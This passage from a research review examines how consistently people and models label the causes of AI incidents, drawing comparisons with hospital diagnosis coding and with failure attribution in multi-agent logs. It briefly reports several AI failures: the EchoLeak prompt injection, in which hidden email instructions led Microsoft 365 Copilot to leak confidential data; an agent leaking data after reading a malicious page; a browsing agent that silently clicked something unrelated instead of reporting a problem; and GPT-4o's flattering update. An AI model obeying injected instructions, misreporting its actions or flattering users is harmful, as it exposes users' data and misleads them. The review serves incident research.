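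In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) designed a reporting form for attacks on AI systems, with many fields that coders fill in freely. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 synthetic logs of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools. About half of the logs were unsafe, and for each of these, annotators chose where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted.

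| Study | Cases compared | Coders | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 10 incidents | 2 reviewers | Harm severity; EU AI Act risk level | Weighted κ 0.31; 0.56 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 child-related incidents | 2 team members | Harm categories; failure modes; worst-case flag (yes or no) | α 0.73; α 0.67; κ 0.58 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 security incidents | 3 of the authors | Open tags | Mean Jaccard index 0.71 |
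| Ranganathan and colleagues | 31 service incidents | 5 engineers, then a second labelling | 4 root causes | κ 0.89 |
| Bajaj | 20 failures | The author and an outside engineer | 6 failure classes | κ 1.00 |
| Li and colleagues | 50 synthetic logs | 3 graduate students | 8 risk sources; 14 failure modes; 10 harms | 84.7%; 67.3%; 84.7% match with an answer key |

The last column mixes several measures, so its figures cannot be ranked. The Jaccard index, which does not correct for chance agreement, is the number of tags that two coders share divided by the number of different tags that either of them used. If each coder gives an incident six tags and five are the same, they have used seven different tags, and the index is 5/7, or 0.71.

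The percentages from Li and colleagues measure how often each student matched the benchmark's final labels, which five reviewers had already audited. Two students would match each other less often. If each matches the failure-mode labels 67.3% of the time and their errors are independent, they would agree on 45% to 56% of the logs, depending on how often they choose the same wrong label. The same calculation for risk source gives 72% to 74%.

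### Neighbouring categories

Jiao and colleagues provide the best evidence of how consistently coders can classify incidents from public reports. They compared two coders' labels for 150 randomly chosen incidents, far more than in the MIT pilot, and measured agreement before the coders discussed them. Their alpha for failure modes only just reaches Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. They don't report raw agreement, but judging from their alphas and category counts, the coders probably chose different failure modes for roughly 27% of the incidents and different harm categories for roughly 20%.

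Coders agreed least on failure modes that are close in meaning. One such pair was violating the norms of a setting (for example, putting a chatbot that discusses adult topics into an app full of teenagers) and failing to comply with regulations. These are two of the three largest failure modes, and together they cover 625 incidents, or 47% of the total. The other pair was improper use and malicious use. This distinction is similar to the MIT one between unintentional and intentional, so coders may also disagree on that label.

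Harms can be as hard to code as causes, or harder. The students in the ATBench study matched the key equally often on risk source and on harm, and less often only on failure mode. Bieringer and colleagues found the largest disagreements in the fields about harm, where two of the three coders had much less background than the third. The coders also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, and Bieringer and colleagues know of no standard procedure for deciding this.

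The number of categories explains some of the differences in agreement. Coders choosing among 14 failure modes have more ways to disagree than coders choosing among four root causes. But the students did equally well with ten harms and eight risk sources, and in the child-related study the yes-or-no flag had the lowest score. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement over failure modes to categories that are close in meaning. Missing evidence is a less likely explanation, since the students had the complete log of what each agent did. The MIT taxonomy has only three options per dimension, but that alone does not make the choice between them clear.

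The ATBench study also compares people and models more fairly than the MIT pilot, because it scored both against the same answer key. The best model, a small one trained specially to diagnose unsafe agents, identified the risk source in 46.8% of unsafe logs and the failure mode in 16.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33.6% and 13.5%. The students scored much higher on both, although they labelled only 50 logs and the models labelled all 497 unsafe ones. Bieringer and colleagues also found that ChatGPT agreed with human coders less than the coders agreed with each other, with an index of about 0.55. Newer models may do better, but neither study supports a general claim that models already classify causes as consistently as people.

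### Shared rules and practice

Ranganathan and colleagues prepared their coders much more thoroughly than the MIT pilot did. Two raters labelled about a fifth of the incidents using a draft rulebook, reconciled their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To test reliability, the team independently relabelled a random 31 of those incidents, about six from each engineer.

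The resulting kappa is 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. Ranganathan and colleagues put raw agreement at about 90%, but a kappa this high fits better with 94%, or 29 matches out of 31. About 60% of all the incidents fell into one category, so coders would agree by chance a little over 40% of the time.

The coders also had better evidence than a news article provides, including internal logs and engineers' accounts of what went wrong. They had a simple rule for incidents with several causes, which was to choose the one that appears earliest in the incident summary.

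This rule makes agreement easy but the labels somewhat less valid. The rulebook counts timeouts as failures of the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and bad nodes (faulty machines) as infrastructure failures. If an engineer writes "requests timed out because of a bad node", both coders choose the inference engine because the timeout comes first. They would both choose infrastructure if the engineer had written "a bad node made requests time out". The coders would agree perfectly either way, but the label would depend on the word order. Inference engine failures are the largest category in the study, and it is hard to know how much of that comes from how engineers tend to begin their summaries.

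Li and colleagues used a related rule for risk source, asking annotators for the earliest factor that introduced the unsafe condition. For failure mode, annotators had to weigh unsafe behaviours against each other to pick the "dominant" one, which may partly explain why they agreed less with the key on failure modes. But a rule about the order of events does not guarantee high agreement. Jiao and colleagues told coders to record the failure closest to the harm and still got an alpha of only 0.67.

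### Authors testing their own schemes

The perfect kappa in Bajaj's study should be interpreted with the most caution. Bajaj labelled all 50 failures alone. A machine learning engineer at Meta then labelled 20 of them using only the six definitions and a description of each incident, without examples or prior discussion. Their labels for those 20 were identical.

That is a sound procedure, but with only 20 cases, the 95% interval for agreement still extends down to 84%. The engineer also wrote one of the papers on production failures that Bajaj cites and compares with the new taxonomy, as Bajaj discloses. Someone who has already published a study of similar failures is likely to find the definitions more natural than an ordinary coder would, though this doesn't mean that the engineer's labels were biased.

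The engineer found four of the cases ambiguous but chose the same class as Bajaj each time. Two involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. In those two, the mechanism fit one class and the legal consequences fit another, and both coders classified by the consequences. In a third case, an error by a Waymo self-driving car, both chose "evaluation failure" because the material gave a gap in the evaluation data as "the named cause", so they only had to match that cause to a definition.

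Another result in the study supports the same conclusion. Bajaj wrote a simple program that looks for keywords in the titles and descriptions, and it reproduced the author's label for 49 of the 50 failures. Bajaj developed the keywords on these same incidents, so the program might do much worse on new ones, but the wording of the descriptions still seems to strongly indicate the class. News reports about AI incidents often contain several competing explanations that a coder has to choose between.

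In most of these studies, at least some of the coders belonged to the team that built the scheme. Bieringer and colleagues had two of their authors code 16 incidents, revised the questions, and then had three authors test the new version on five incidents. Jiao and colleagues also used members of their own team. People who helped develop a category know what it is supposed to include, even where the written definition is vague. Their agreement therefore probably overstates how well regulators and other researchers would agree if they had only the definitions.

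### Projects that discuss disagreements without measuring them

Some studies have two people code every incident but do not report how often they differed. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), two researchers classified the causes of 202 privacy and ethical incidents and the entities responsible. Each week they independently coded the same batch of reports, then met to resolve disagreements and refine the codes. The paper's description of its method covers these meetings in detail but gives no agreement figure.

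Agreement between the coders would have been awkward to calculate early on, because the codes were still changing and an incident could have several causes. But the researchers could have measured it in the last round. Without that measurement, readers can't tell whether the main findings were obvious to both coders or came out of long discussions.

The researchers found organisational causes, such as using people's data without informed consent, in 58% of incidents, human causes in 34%, and technical causes within the AI system in 12%. The MIT tracker, by contrast, lists AI as the entity in 71%. The two projects cover different incidents, and the tracker has no separate category for organisations, so the difference is not evidence that either set of coders made mistakes. But even if two coders agreed completely under each scheme, the schemes could lead regulators to focus on different causes.

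The CSET taxonomy team made reducing variation between annotators one of its main aims. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeated work on the definitions, examples and annotation process reduced this variation. Questions about the setting in which the harm occurred also helped, by directing annotators to the essential details. Some variation remained, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harms were particularly difficult to annotate, since it is often unclear whether such a harm definitely occurred or only could have.

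Paeth and colleagues do not quantify the improvement, but the AI Incident Database publishes the individual CSET annotators' labels, so other researchers can calculate agreement. Most of the fields concern harm, but annotators also had to judge whether they could link the harm directly to the AI system's behaviour. Measuring agreement on that question would be especially useful, because the MIT entity label requires a similar judgment.

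## What the written record leaves out

CSET's annotators, like most people who label public AI incidents, depend heavily on news stories. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI incident databases, which cover many industries, have nothing comparable to the investigators who establish why an aviation accident happened. A typical news story describes what a system did and whom it hurt, but it seldom includes the model's version, its settings or logs of its inputs and outputs.

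*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. It notes that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and contain too many cases about large, English-speaking AI companies.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish unavailable facts from unattainable ones. An unavailable fact is missing from the public record, although somebody may know it, such as how a company configured its model or how many people the system harmed. An unattainable fact is one that nobody can recover, perhaps because the system never logged its inputs or someone destroyed the logs. A law requiring companies to report incidents would reveal many unavailable facts but no unattainable ones.

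Reports of car crashes often lack the technical details a coder would need to tell different failures apart, such as braking unexpectedly on a highway and misreading a stop sign. One database entry covers a US regulator's investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A coder has little choice but to give all of those accidents the same label, even if their causes differed.

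Paeth and colleagues also classify causation itself as something that may be impossible to establish. The but-for test depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. The judgment is easier when a chatbot quotes a wrong fare and a customer relies on it, because few steps separate the error from the harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is much harder to judge whether officials would have accused the same families without the algorithm, and even complete logs might not be enough to tell.

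### How missing facts affect agreement

Suppose two coders label 100 incidents as caused by a human or by an AI system. The articles give the correct cause for 60 incidents, the wrong cause for 10 and no cause for the other 30. Humans caused 15 of those 30, and AI systems caused the other 15. Both coders copy any stated cause, so their results depend on how they handle the 30 unexplained incidents.

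| Labels for the 30 unexplained incidents | Incidents on which the coders agree | Incidents each coder labels correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders always choose AI | 100 | 75 |
| Each coder tosses a coin | 85 on average | 75 on average |
| One always chooses AI, the other always human | 70 | 75 |
| Both coders always choose "Other" | 100 | 60, with 30 marked as unclear |

The coders in the first three rows are equally accurate, but their agreement ranges from 70% to 100%. Two coders who both habitually blame the AI system will look perfectly reliable, while two with opposite habits will look much less reliable. The 10 misreported incidents raise agreement in every row because both coders repeat the same mistake. Choosing "Other" produces the fewest correct labels, but it shows readers which causes are unknown.

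A single extra fact can change the best label. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI, brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a company statement that someone had modified Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to direct it towards a specific response on a political topic. That makes human the better label for the entity. Without the statement, coders would have had little chance of choosing it, and two who had seen only Grok's replies could reasonably have agreed on AI.

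### Marking causes as known or potential

The GMF scheme deals with missing facts by having annotators mark every label as "known" or "potential". "Known" means the annotator is nearly certain the label applies, while "potential" means the annotator has only above-average confidence in it. Annotators also link each label to passages in the reports and explain their reasoning in a comment.

Pittaras and McGregor have annotators begin with the system's goal, which the reports nearly always reveal. If the system translated text, for example, the annotator looks up earlier incidents involving translation and uses their labels, along with expert knowledge, to infer how the system probably worked. The annotator then searches for incidents with the same goal and method, and uses them to infer what probably went wrong.

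In the first 41 incidents, expert annotators marked 48.68% of their labels as known and 51.32% as potential. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. Across all 41 incidents, that is about 304 labels, of which about 148 were known. If all the goals were known, then only about 99 of the 255 labels for methods and failure causes were, or 39%. The overall share of known labels therefore probably overstates how often the annotators knew the technical details.

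Researchers can use the marks to count failure causes with and without the speculative ones. But the guesses are still not independent, because two annotators who look up the same earlier incidents will tend to draw the same inference. A wrong label on an early case can also spread to later ones. The early figures do not include agreement between annotators on either the labels or the marks.

A plausible label can also be too general to identify the cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The database lists the cause as "distributional bias", but with more information, an investigator might trace the remarks to the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

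The MIT taxonomy has no equivalent of the "potential" mark. A coder who cannot tell who caused an incident is supposed to choose "Other", but the tracker's classifier does this for under 1% of incidents. Coders need less evidence to identify who caused an incident than to identify a technical fault, so they should be uncertain less often. Still, the GMF experts had to infer about half of their labels from similar news reports, which makes it more likely that the classifier uses "Other" too rarely.

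### What investigators need to know about AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Ezell and colleagues describe three kinds of causes for an agent's failures: system factors, which come from how the developer built the agent; contextual factors, which come from its surroundings, such as a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. One incident can involve all three. Ezell and colleagues list the information an investigator would need to work out which factors contributed.

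| Information | Examples | Questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | User and system prompts, web pages and emails the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, timestamps | What were the agent's instructions, and where did it go wrong? |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, training methods, record of recent changes, access for rerunning the incident | Did a design choice or an update contribute? |
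| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, error messages, the tool's state before and after | Did a tool fail, or did the agent have more access than it needed? |

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. The public accounts don't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning.

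The missing details would matter less for the MIT labels. If a criminal had used EchoLeak to steal data, a coder could label the cause as human and intentional under either explanation. But a coder classifying technical failures would need to distinguish between the two explanations, because they call for different repairs.

Facts missing from an incident report can become impossible to recover within weeks, and the best evidence may no longer exist by the time a journalist hears about the incident. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored no data by default.

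Full access to a system doesn't always reveal the cause either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had its own training records, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. An agent's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its actions. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, likewise considers it difficult to determine causes from a system's observable characteristics, and suggests a mandatory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate.

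Coders also need records of human decisions alongside technical logs. Sidhu and colleagues include risk assessments, oversight arrangements and approvals among the records that could show whether an organisation's choices contributed to an incident. Without them, a coder sees the AI system's last action but may not see the earlier decision that made it possible. In the European Commission's reporting template, the "likely cause" comes first and the definitive root cause is left to a final report. A database entry based on early news coverage may never be updated with that later finding.

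### Hospital coding from clinicians' notes

Hospitals face a similar problem when they record diagnoses using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a system of codes that also supports billing, health statistics and research. *Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) traces how a patient's illness becomes a code. The patient describes symptoms, and the clinician asks questions, orders tests and writes down a diagnosis. After the patient leaves the hospital, a coder reads the record and chooses the codes.

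Information can be lost at each step from patient to coder. A patient with a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain might mention a headache but not dizziness, and the clinician might then miss the diagnosis. Even if the clinician makes the right diagnosis, the coder cannot code it unless the clinician writes it down. O'Malley and colleagues cite a 1985 study of 1,829 records from the US Veterans Administration, in which omissions accounted for over 40% of physicians' errors.

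The clinician's choice of words can also affect the code. One doctor may describe a stroke as an "intracerebral hemorrhage" and another may call it a "cerebrovascular accident". Both are technically correct, but they lead to different codes under the ninth revision of the ICD. Similarly, the order of the words in engineers' incident summaries at Microsoft could determine which root cause was assigned.

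Ambiguous notes also lead to wrong codes. They caused the largest share of errors in coding blood clots in the lungs, according to *Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data*.

### Recoding the chart and checking the patient

A researcher can test the reliability of ICD codes by giving the same chart to a second coder. O'Malley and colleagues describe a study in which 11 experienced coders reviewed 471 records, knowing that researchers would re-evaluate their work. The coders still differed in at least one field for more than half of the records.

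*Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding* reports that an independent senior coder, who recoded about 464 cases at a Malaysian teaching hospital, disagreed with the original primary diagnosis code in 49.8% of cases (kappa 0.495) and with the secondary diagnosis coding in 81.3% (kappa 0.108). For primary diagnoses, kappa is almost the same as raw agreement because there are so many possible codes that chance agreement was only about 1%. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, a second physician working from the same records usually reached only moderate agreement with the original codes.

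None of these tests can show whether the chart itself is right, because that requires independent evidence of the patient's condition. *Assessing the accuracy of administrative data in health information systems* describes an unusually direct test, in which 45 trained actors visited physicians with symptoms of four common conditions, so the researchers knew the correct diagnosis in advance.

The data contained the correct primary diagnosis for 57% of visits. Physicians made a wrong diagnosis in 13%, forms were missing for 8%, and 22% had data entry errors. (The study's abstract describes the last three figures as shares of errors, but all four add up to 100% of visits.) Recoding the charts would not have revealed the physicians' mistakes.

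Most studies of ICD accuracy compare codes with patients' charts. *Comprehensive review of ICD-9 code accuracies to measure multimorbidity in administrative data* reports this method for 47 of the 51 conditions with validation statistics. *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (2012) covers 32 British studies that checked codes against case notes or clinical registries. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, a review of injury codes, counts both chart review and a physician's diagnosis as the "gold standard" for validity. Comparing a code with the chart can show that the coder misread the chart, but O'Malley and colleagues stress that it does not test whether the diagnosis was correct.

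The people who check the codes may also disagree, which makes any accuracy figure based on their judgments less certain. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* reports that 66.8% of codes in four Tasmanian emergency departments were accurate and 4.3% were incorrect, but the raters agreed on accuracy only 69.3% of the time (kappa 0.52).

Accuracy also varies greatly with the type of code. *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic coding for influenza* compared codes with laboratory results for 16,439 patients. *Validity of Acute Cardiovascular Outcome Diagnoses Recorded in European Electronic Health Records* reviewed studies of heart failure codes, three of which reported main and secondary diagnoses separately. *Validity of Myocardial Infarction Diagnoses in Administrative Databases* (McCormick, Lacaille and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of heart attack codes,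 including causes of death on death certificates. *Research Suggests Use of Billing Codes to Find Diagnoses*, in Healthcare Purchasing News, describes a comparison of hernia codes with medical images.

| Diagnosis code | Share of coded cases that really had the condition |
|---|---|
| Influenza | 94.3% |
| Heart failure, main diagnosis | 88–96% |
| Heart failure, secondary diagnosis | 66–84% |
| Heart attack, cause of death on a certificate | 60% at most, for definite heart attacks |
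| Hernia | 36% |

Influenza has a clear laboratory test, and coding was more accurate when the results arrived before the patient left hospital. The hernia figure covers only the 28,600 coded patients with images. Patients with an obvious hernia may not have needed a scan, so the share among all coded patients could be higher.

Even the influenza codes missed 378 of the 2,759 patients who tested positive, so their sensitivity, the share of true cases that received the code, was 86.3%. Their specificity, the share of other patients who correctly received no influenza code, was 98.9%. The 146 patients wrongly given an influenza code partly offset the missed cases, so the total was only about 8% too low, which shows that a count can be more accurate than the individual labels it is based on.

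### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

O'Malley and colleagues expect ICD codes to be most accurate when a disease has a clear definition and observable signs, qualified physicians document it, experienced coders have full access to the information, and the codes are not new. Causal labels for AI incidents meet few of these conditions.

Hospital records come from people who examined and treated the patient, often with supporting test results. News stories usually come from outsiders who must rely on what victims, companies and courts disclose. Hospital coders who are unsure of a diagnosis are expected to contact the physician, but AI incident coders usually can't contact an engineer.

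Hospital coders also get more training and checking. American coders can earn a professional credential through a two-year or four-year programme. According to *Hospitalization Rates and Comorbidities in Patients with Progressive Supranuclear Palsy in Germany*, reviewers in Germany check up to 20% of coded hospital cases, and hospitals lose money for inadequate coding. The published checks on the MIT labels are staff spot-checks and the ten-incident pilot.

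However, payment can distort hospital codes. In an example from O'Malley and colleagues, recording a urinary tract infection as septicaemia, a more serious condition, increased the payment by more than $2,000. AI incident coders have no such reason to prefer one label, but their sources may, because a company facing a lawsuit benefits if the public blames a user or an unforeseeable malfunction.

The hospital figures cannot be turned into an estimate for AI incidents. ICD coders choose among thousands of codes, which makes agreement harder than choosing among three options. But they usually have better evidence, and they are identifying a patient's condition, which a laboratory can test for in cases such as influenza. Coders of AI incidents have to decide why something happened, and no test can show what would have happened without the AI system.

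Researchers could check coders' labels against independent evidence. They could select AI incidents for which a court or regulator later obtained internal records, give coders only the early news stories, and compare their labels with the later findings. These incidents would probably be more serious than most, and the findings would not settle every question about what would have happened under different conditions. But the comparison would reveal errors that coders share, which rereading the same articles cannot do.

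## Deciding who or what caused the harm, and when

Even complete records would not settle many causal labels, because most incidents have several causes without which the harm would not have happened. The AI Incident Database's editors apply a but-for test, which can identify these necessary causes but cannot rank them. In every entry an AI system is a candidate cause, and in nearly every entry so are the people who built, sold or used it. Coders must choose between them when they assign the entity label.

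### Three labels for one incident

The Air Canada case is simple by the standards of the database, yet at least four events were probably necessary for Jake Moffatt to lose money. The airline put a chatbot on its website, the chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement fares, Moffatt relied on that answer when he bought his ticket, and the airline then refused him a refund.

Slattery and colleagues published their definitions in two versions, a short table and a longer supplementary note. The AI Incident Database displays the note's wording. A coder can defend any of the three entity labels, depending on which version they use.

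A coder who chooses "human" can cite the short definition, which requires a decision or action by humans. Launching the chatbot and refusing the refund both fit. The note also gives poor choices of training data as an example of a human cause, so a person can be the cause without taking part in the conversation that went wrong.

A coder could choose "AI" because the chatbot produced the false statement. The note lists "generating harmful content" among the actions of an AI system, and the airline's decision to launch the chatbot had cost Moffatt nothing until the chatbot gave its answer.

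The short definition of "Other" includes a risk that "arises from human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone". The harm in Moffatt's case required both the chatbot's wrong answer and Moffatt's reliance on it.

This last argument applies to nearly every incident, because somebody has to sit in the car, believe the fake video or act on the risk score. A coder who took the definition literally would put most of the database under "Other", so coders have to read it more narrowly, but Slattery and colleagues don't specify how narrowly. Their longer note doesn't mention interaction and reserves "Other" for cases in which the main entity is neither a human nor an AI system, or is ambiguous. Two careful coders could disagree about Moffatt's case simply because they had read different versions of the definition.

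### How often coders use "Other"

The table compares the labels Slattery and colleagues gave to 1,480 descriptions of risks with those the tracker's language model gave to 988 incidents. The percentages are rounded, so some columns do not add up to exactly 100%.

| Label | Option | Share of risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 42% | 71% |
| | Human | 38% | 28% |
| | Other | 21% | 1% |
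| Timing | Pre-deployment | 13% | 2% |
| | Post-deployment | 62% | 97% |
| | Other | 25% | 1% |

Slattery and colleagues note that the documents they coded rarely discussed interaction between people and AI systems in depth. They also excluded 136 risks from the causal coding because the descriptions gave too little information. The remaining statements were still short and general, so coders classified a fifth of them as "Other".

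The language model hardly ever did so. If its instructions follow the longer note, which leaves out interaction, that omission could explain much of the gap. If "Other" were as common among incidents as among risks, and all the extra cases had been moved from "AI", the AI share would fall from 71% to about 51%.

### Dating the cause or the harm

The timing of an incident is hard to label when a flaw enters a system during training and harms people after release. The update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering is a good test case.

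A coder could call this pre-deployment, because the flaw existed before anyone outside the company used the updated model. The longer note supports this reading, since its example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability from a coding error, which would usually cause harm later. Another coder could choose post-deployment, because users received the flattering replies only after the release, and GPT-4o had already been public for some time.

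A coder could also make a good case for "Other". Slattery and colleagues used it for risks relevant to both phases, and a flaw that begins in training and does harm in use seems to qualify. They acknowledge that dividing risks into before and after deployment is a simplification, because developers now release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles.

Much of the difficulty comes from the choice of verb. The short definitions refer to when a risk "occurs", while the note describes pre-deployment risks as those that "arise" before the system is in use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's June 2026 update describes the label as the stage that the harm "stems from". A coder who follows the first wording will tend to date the harm, and one who follows the last will date its cause. Bieringer and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in their security incident form by asking which stage the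 model was in "when the incident occurred". Coders can agree on that more easily, but it doesn't date the cause.

The 2% pre-deployment share that the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports partly reflects the kinds of incidents that happen. A system that only its developers use can harm few members of the public. Deliberate misuse, which the note gives as an example of a post-deployment risk, is also common, and the AI Incident Database's taxonomy page lists 283 of the 988 incidents under malicious actors and misuse.

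But other labels on the same page suggest that the model usually records when the harm happened rather than when its cause arose. It put 253 incidents under lack of capability or robustness and 115 under unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. Systems that can't cope with certain conditions or that treat groups unequally often had those flaws when they were released. If only one in five of these 368 incidents came from a flaw present at release, about 74 would be pre-deployment cases, but the model labelled only 22 incidents that way in the whole set.

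The yearly figures also suggest that the timing label does not track causes. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while incidents involving generated video, voices and images rose sharply. If the label tracked causes, the earlier years should have had noticeably more pre-deployment incidents, but the pre-deployment share was never more than a few percent.

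The 2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of incidents caused during development. A regulator who read it as that share would conclude that better testing before release could prevent almost no incidents.

### Finding the decisive error in a failed run

The closest experimental evidence on choosing one cause among several comes from studies of teams of AI agents. One language-model agent might plan the work while another browses the web and a third writes code. Software logs their messages and actions as numbered steps. When the team fails at its task, an annotator can read the log and try to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure.

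Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, assembled 184 failure logs from 127 agent systems into a dataset called Who&When. They define a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

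In the corrected run, everything before step t stays the same, and the later actions change as needed to be correct. A run can contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues select the earliest:

(i*, t*) = the decisive pair (i, t) with the smallest t

This is a but-for test with a tie-break. The test is easy to meet because the later actions are also corrected. Read literally, it would even count a mistake at step 2 that another agent noticed and repaired at step 3, although that mistake had nothing to do with the failure.

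Three experts on AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one agent, one step and a reason. Each expert flagged the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30% of their total. The experts then voted on each other's doubtful cases, with an average disagreement of about 20%, and discussed them until everyone agreed. Finally, they checked one another's labels and reopened any that seemed inconsistent. The process took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log.

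The 15% to 30% figure measures the experts' own doubt, so it is not comparable with the agreement figures for incident coders. Only one expert labelled each log at first, and the study does not report how often a second expert, working independently, would have chosen the same step.

The experts' written guideline also differed from the formal definition. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were supposed to choose the one whose mistake was the "most serious". Suppose one agent misreads a date at step 3 and another invents a source at step 20, and correcting either mistake would have saved the run. Under the formal definition, the answer is the first agent, but an expert following the guideline could reasonably choose the second. The experts also had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

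In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In 7 of those, they found no clear error at the step the experts had chosen. In 9, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible point of failure, and in 5, the agents had coordinated poorly. In one run, the agent directing the team told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. Instead of reporting the problem, the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated. Ma and colleagues thought it inappropriate to blame either agent alone.

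They were arguing for a different approach to debugging, in which engineers change a suspected step and rerun the task. Their sample of 29 cases is also small. Still, the reruns gave them another reason to doubt that each failure has one cause, because different repairs could each make the same failed run succeed. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar situation for an agent that leaks private data after reading a malicious web page. The developer might prevent the leak either by filtering the agent's inputs better or by blocking the page.

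### When experts can mark several causes

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirement to choose one step. Three paid experts with at least five years of experience in AI each read all 289 logs in its dataset, MP-Bench. They judged every step separately, marking whether it helped cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on which strategy was correct.

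All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one expert marked. Two experts marked another 27.8%, and one expert marked the remaining 56.1%.

In and colleagues also report that disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%. They count a disagreement when one expert marks a step and the other does not. The percentages above imply an average of about 56% if the calculation covers only steps that somebody marked, so the 60% probably leaves out the many steps that all three considered harmless. The figure also doesn't mean the experts would have named different main causes in 60% of runs. If one expert marks steps 3 and 9 and another marks only step 3, they disagree about step 9 but might both choose step 3 if they had to pick one.

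In and colleagues conclude that a failure can have several valid attributions at once. Their main argument is that a team of agents can often reach the same goal by different routes, and a step is a mistake only in comparison with the route the analyst has in mind. They give the example of one analyst who expects the agents to search the web first and another who accepts starting with code. The two analysts will blame different steps even though both have read the log correctly.

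A database that assigns one label per incident could still use a stated rule to select one cause. Zhang and colleagues accept that a run may have several decisive errors and take the earliest by convention, which doesn't imply that the others were unimportant.

This reply works if the analysts agree on the list of errors and differ only on which to put first. The MP-Bench experts disagreed about the list. They could mark every step they thought had contributed, yet more than half of the marked steps had only one expert's support. Some experts may have been stricter than others, but a rule such as "take the earliest error" cannot settle a disagreement about whether the earliest candidate was an error.

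### How well stated rules work

Several later studies gave annotators a rule, and their results give some idea of how much it helps. The least encouraging results come from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 graduate students in computer science were told to find the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired before the end of the run. This rule excludes harmless early slips. The students had the full history of each run and practised on 100 logs first. When two of them labelled the same log, they chose the same responsible role 66.1% of the time and the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart.

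Other studies found much higher agreement. In *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, annotators chose exactly the same step in 85.8% of cases before discussion. They had received a briefing on how the final symptom differs from the earliest causal mistake. For coding agents, *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 on the earliest decisive error.

Two high scores need more caution. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 on one set of runs, but only after removing every run on which no two of the three annotators agreed. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, but both annotators reviewed the same draft written by a language model, so they may have accepted the same mistakes.

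Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead asked for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and took into account which agents were responsible for catching mistakes.

| Study | Rule for choosing the step | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, LongRCA Bench | Earliest decisive error left unrepaired | 66.1% on role; 40.3% on step |
| *CUADebug* | Earliest causal mistake | 85.8% on step |
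| *TrajAudit* | Earliest decisive error | κ 0.78 on step |
| Chen and colleagues | Point at which failure became inevitable | α 0.72 on agent; α 0.64 on step |

Log length may explain some of the spread. The LongRCA runs average 156 steps, and the runs in *TrajAudit* about 52. A longer log gives annotators more steps to choose from and more room for an early error to pass unnoticed through later work. The tasks and the annotators' training also differed, so these studies cannot show how much of the agreement is due to the rule.

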